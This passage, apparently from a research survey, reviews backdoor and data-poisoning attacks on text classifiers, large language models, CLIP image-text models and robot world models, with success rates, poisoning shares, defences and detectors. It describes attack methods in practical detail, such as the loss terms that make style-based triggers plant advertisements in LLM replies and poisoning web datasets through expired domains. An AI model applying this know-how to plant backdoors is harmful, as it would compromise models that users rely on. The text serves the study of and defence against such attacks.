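Most of the experiments described so far used small image classifiers. Since 2021, researchers have also planted backdoors in models that read text, models that learn from captioned pictures, and models that predict what a robot will see. The poisoned share of the training data has ranged from a fifth for some text triggers to one example in 10,000 for a patch on captioned pictures.

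### Sentence structure as a trigger

The first text backdoors inserted something into the passage, such as the meaningless word "cf" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". These insertions resemble a patch on an image, and a filter for out-of-place words can find them. The text equivalent of a global image trigger is a property of the whole passage, such as its grammar or style.

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence pattern as the trigger, with a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. Of the twenty patterns most common in their paraphrasing program's training data, they chose this one because it was the rarest in the victim's training data. The program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The researchers discarded clumsy paraphrases and gave the rest the target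 label.

The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on film reviews, offensive language and news topics. One defence cut the success rate of triggers made from inserted words or sentences to about 50 per cent, but the grammatical trigger's rate stayed above 90 per cent.

However, the attack used a lot of poisoned data. Qi, Li and colleagues poisoned 20 per cent of the training set, or 30 per cent if the victim would later retrain the model on clean data. The overlay that Tajalli and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 needed 0.3 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Qi, Li and colleagues chose the rate that gave the strongest attack while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points, not the lowest rate that worked. Researchers still use the trigger to test defences. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) applies it to 10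 per cent of the examples outside the target class.

### Success without a backdoor

A related attack rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives its success rate as above 90 per cent. But Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found that most of this success had nothing to do with poisoning. They gave the rewritten texts to models trained only on clean data and counted how often those models chose the target label anyway. These are some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model, in per cent:

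| Texts and trigger | Target label from clean model | Target label from poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Bible style | 80.0 | 94.7 |
| Hate speech, Bible style | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Film reviews, sentence structure | 25.5 | 98.2 |
| Offensive language, sentence structure | 3.8 | 99.2 |
| Film reviews, inserted word | 8.9 | 100 |

Some rewritten texts were so unlike the training data that the clean model got them wrong. Others had changed in meaning, so the target label was correct. Shen and colleagues therefore propose subtracting the clean model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. By this measure, sentence structure is a strong trigger and style is a weak one.

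Subtracting the clean model's rate can understate an attack's effect, because a clean model that already gives the target label 80 per cent of the time leaves only 20 points to gain. On film reviews, poisoning with the Bible style achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain, so the model had learned the style. On hate speech, it achieved about a tenth.

The same check matters less for images, because the overlays and warps that Abad and colleagues tried on clean models had no effect. Rewriting a sentence changes its content far more than a faint overlay changes a photograph's.

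### Models that write replies

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) replaces special paraphrasing software with a large language model that rewrites the text in any chosen style. This makes the rewriting easier, but the triggers are still hard to plant. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes syntax and style as less effective triggers than single words.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to make models add a sentence advertising a website whenever a request came in a certain style. They poisoned 20 per cent of each model's fine-tuning examples. On LLaMA-3.1, an open model from 2024, ordinary fine-tuning gave success rates of 11.0 per cent for Shakespearean style, 10.5 for poetry, 8.0 for informal language, 2.0 for legal language and 1.5 for step-by-step structure. When the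 trigger was an inserted sentence instead of a style, the attack succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time.

Wei and colleagues trace the failure to the loss function, which gives every word of a reply equal weight. The advertisement is a small part of a long reply, so the model can do well in training without learning when to add it. They added one term to the loss that rewards the advertisement after a triggered request and another that penalises it after an ordinary one. The Shakespearean-style trigger then worked 94 per cent of the time. This figure applies only to an attacker who controls training, as do the strongest results for warped images.

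### A few hundred captions

CLIP models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs together and others apart. To classify a photograph, the user compares its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some training pictures and gives them captions that name the target.

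*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) introduced backdoor attacks on contrastive image-text models, using collections of 3 million and 15 million pairs, with no statistically significant loss of clean accuracy. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of defences, used 1,500 poisoned pairs out of 3 million. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues needed to poison only 0.01 per cent of the pairs when the trigger was a patch, or about 230 of the 2.3 million they could still download. An attacker could place that many without breaking into any system, because such datasets are usually lists of links, and whoever buys an expired domain can change the images at its links.

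Huang and colleagues also compared patches with global triggers, looking roughly for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack worked well. The last two columns give the AUROC of one of their detectors (0.5 is guessing):

| Trigger | Pairs poisoned, ResNet / transformer (%) | Success, ResNet (%) | Success, transformer (%) | Detection, ResNet | Detection, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
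| Patch | 0.01 / 0.1 | 100 | 99.8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Patch, original captions | 0.07 / 0.07 | 95.0 | 19.0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Overlay | 0.1 / 0.1 | 75.9 | 95.8 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Warp | 0.1 / 0.1 | 83.8 | 12.2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Stripes | 0.1 / 0.1 | 67.3 | 82.9 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Colour filter | 0.1 / 0.1 | 78.7 | 41.4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the ResNet, the global triggers succeeded less often than the patch, even with ten times as much poison. On the vision transformer, the overlay succeeded almost as often as the patch at the same poisoning rate, while the warp mostly failed, as it had in Tajalli and colleagues' transformer. The models were weak, classifying only 15 to 17 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, so the exact rates may not hold for a CLIP model trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs.

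### Why so little poison is easy to find

Scarce poison was harder for the filters of 2018 to 2021 to find, but Huang and colleagues exploit the scarcity. Their detector compares each picture with its nearest neighbours in a random batch:

score(q) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of [ d_k(q) / d_k(o) ]

where d_k is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A picture in a sparse region whose neighbours lie in denser ones scores above 1. Triggered pictures gather in a small region far from everything else. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, however, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains on average one-tenth of a poisoned pair. A poisoned picture is therefore usually alone in its region, with only distant clean pictures for neighbours.

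The researchers scored the whole dataset with a refined version of this method, removed the highest-scoring 10 per cent and retrained the ResNet. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, though the colour filter and a combination of three triggers with different targets succeeded slightly more often. Clean accuracy hardly changed, partly because this step also removed junk, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available".

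The method needs no class labels or trusted data, and it took 15 minutes on four processors once the defender had trained a model on the suspect data. It is weakest against a patch on pictures that keep their original captions, which was much harder to detect when the model was a transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet and then training whatever model the defender wants.

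### A backdoor that nobody seems to have planted

Huang and colleagues noticed many similar images with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", among the highest-scoring pictures in the original, unpoisoned dataset. There were 798 of them, about 0.03 per cent of the data, which is more than three times the share needed to plant a backdoor with a deliberate patch.

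They used a form of trigger inversion to search for a pattern that would make a model match any picture to this caption. On their own model, the recovered pattern worked on 92.38 per cent of ImageNet test images. On a public model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on a larger collection, it worked on 98.92 per cent.

This is evidence of a backdoor in a downloadable model, but nothing suggests that anyone planted it deliberately. Repeated stock pictures would explain the cake. Trigger inversion can also find patterns that fool ordinary models, as Lukas and Kerschbaum pointed out, although the repeated caption makes coincidence less likely here. Researchers planted all the deliberate backdoors in the text, image-text and world-model studies as experiments, so the studies show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it.

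### A trigger for every class

*IU* plants 1,000 backdoors in one model, one for each ImageNet class, so that an attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives when it is used. Each trigger is a different pattern of faint noise added to the whole image.

Poisoning a hundred or so images for every class would take about a tenth of the dataset. *IU* reduces this number by linking similar classes in a graph and using a neural network to compute related triggers for them, so that learning one trigger helps the victim's model learn others. With two poisoned images per class, or 0.16 per cent of the data, its average success rate on a ResNet-18 was 72.0 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for an earlier method with visible overlays. With eight images per class, *IU* reached 93.8 per cent and the earlier method 92.9 per cent.

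The attacker computes the triggers with a ResNet, and they transfer poorly to a vision transformer at the lowest poisoning rate, two images per class, where the attack succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time. With eight images per class it succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time, so the transformer could learn the noise given enough poisoned images.

STRIP and SCALE-UP did worse than guessing against *IU*. Fine-tuning, pruning and NAD lowered its success rate by less than eight points when clean accuracy was allowed to fall by no more than two points. The claim that the trigger is imperceptible has less support, since it rests on sample images and similarity scores. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the LPIPS distance from the original was 0.280, hardly better than the 0.297 for the visible overlays.

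*PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for vision transformers, which cut a picture into squares. Its trigger is a faint change to any one square rather than to the whole image. Moving a patch trigger often disables it on convolutional networks, but a transformer trained with the trigger in one square also responded to it in neighbouring squares, because the network relates every square to every other. The attacker must control training, which uses several trigger positions and adjusts the trigger and the model in turn. The average success rate was 99.13 per cent wherever the trigger appeared.

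### A robot's imagined future

A latent world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, its latent state, and predicts how that state will change after each possible action. A separate controller uses the predictions to choose actions. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if a victim downloads a world model that an attacker has trained. The victim supplies the controller, the goal and clean data, and never sees the trigger before deployment. All the experiments were in simulation.

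The attacker cannot tie the trigger directly to an action, because the world model does not choose actions. The attack works in two stages. The first trains the encoder, the part that compresses images, to send every triggered image to one chosen point z*:

‖e(T(o)) − z*‖²

where o is an image and e(T(o)) is the latent state of its triggered version. The second distorts the predictions around z* so that the attacker's chosen action looks best. A controller that searches for the best plan then selects that action by itself. Without the part of the loss aimed at the planner's search, the attack controlled none of the triggered steps. With it, the figure was 95 per cent on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. A step counts as controlled if the cosine similarity between the robot's action and the attacker's exceeds 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

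With the poisoned model, a red patch reduced the arm's success from 78.0 to 10.7 per cent. Part of that fall came from the patch itself, which also reduced a clean model's success from 81 to 52 per cent, though it did not steer that model towards the attacker's action. In a walking task, the patch had no effect on a robot trained with a clean model, but it reduced the score of one trained with the poisoned model from 961 to 42.

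Fine-tuning the arm's world model on clean data cut the controlled steps to 39 per cent, and NAD cut them to 27 per cent, but the arm still failed at least nine times in ten when the patch was present. Neither repair made any difference for the walking robot. Much heavier retraining removed the backdoor but also reduced the robot's normal performance by about a third.

The detector STRIP perfectly separated patched images from clean ones. It also perfectly separated images with faint noise from clean ones when it compared latent states instead of actions. Riaño and colleagues then trained a version of the backdoor that stops working when images are blended, and STRIP did no better than chance against it. Even with a perfect detector, a robot in motion cannot simply decline to act on a suspicious image.

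### How faint can the trigger be?

Riaño and colleagues repeated the arm experiment with five triggers and changed nothing else. A clean model succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

| Trigger | Part of the image changed | Success without the trigger (%) | Similarity to attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | Small square | 78.0 ± 9.1 | 0.95 |
| New body colour | The arm | 74.0 ± 3.5 | 0.95 |
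| Blue tint | Whole image | 74.0 ± 8.5 | 0.98 |
| Noise, up to 32 steps of 255 | Whole image | 80.7 ± 7.6 | 0.96 |
| Noise, up to 8 steps of 255 | Whole image | 45.0 ± 39.6 | 0.91 |

Even the faintest noise gave the attacker control in 95 per cent of triggered steps, but the arm's average performance without the trigger fell to 45 per cent. A spread of almost 40 points suggests that some runs stayed close to normal while others collapsed. Riaño and colleagues attribute the drop to the encoder's failure to distinguish clean images from triggered ones.

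The encoder must keep a clean image's latent state unchanged while mapping the triggered version of that image to z*. If the noise is a quarter as strong, the two images are a quarter as far apart, but their latent states must be as far apart as before, so the encoder must respond four times as steeply to the difference. If it fails to learn this, it may also map clean images towards z*, and the controller then takes the attacker's action when no trigger is present.

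A simple inequality shows why the attacker cannot escape this by redesigning the controller. Let P be the distribution of latent states for clean images and Q the distribution for triggered ones. For any controller that sees the scene only through the encoder,

(share of triggered steps controlled) − (share of clean steps controlled) ≤ D(P, Q)

where D is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. To control 95 per cent of triggered steps and only 5 per cent of clean ones, the attacker needs a distance of at least 0.90. The triggered images may look as much like clean images as the attacker can manage, but their latent states must hardly overlap with clean ones.

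Another experiment supports this account. When the researchers removed the term that sends triggered images to z*, the red patch still controlled 64.9 per cent of steps, compared with 12 per cent for the faint noise. The patch still worked because the rest of the model could pick up such an obvious signal.

A trigger can be fainter than eight steps and still work. LIRA's backdoor worked with noise of little more than one step, probably because training the noise and the classifier together teaches the network to separate images that differ very little. The arm experiment covers only one task, and its results varied so much between runs that the point at which normal behaviour breaks down is uncertain.
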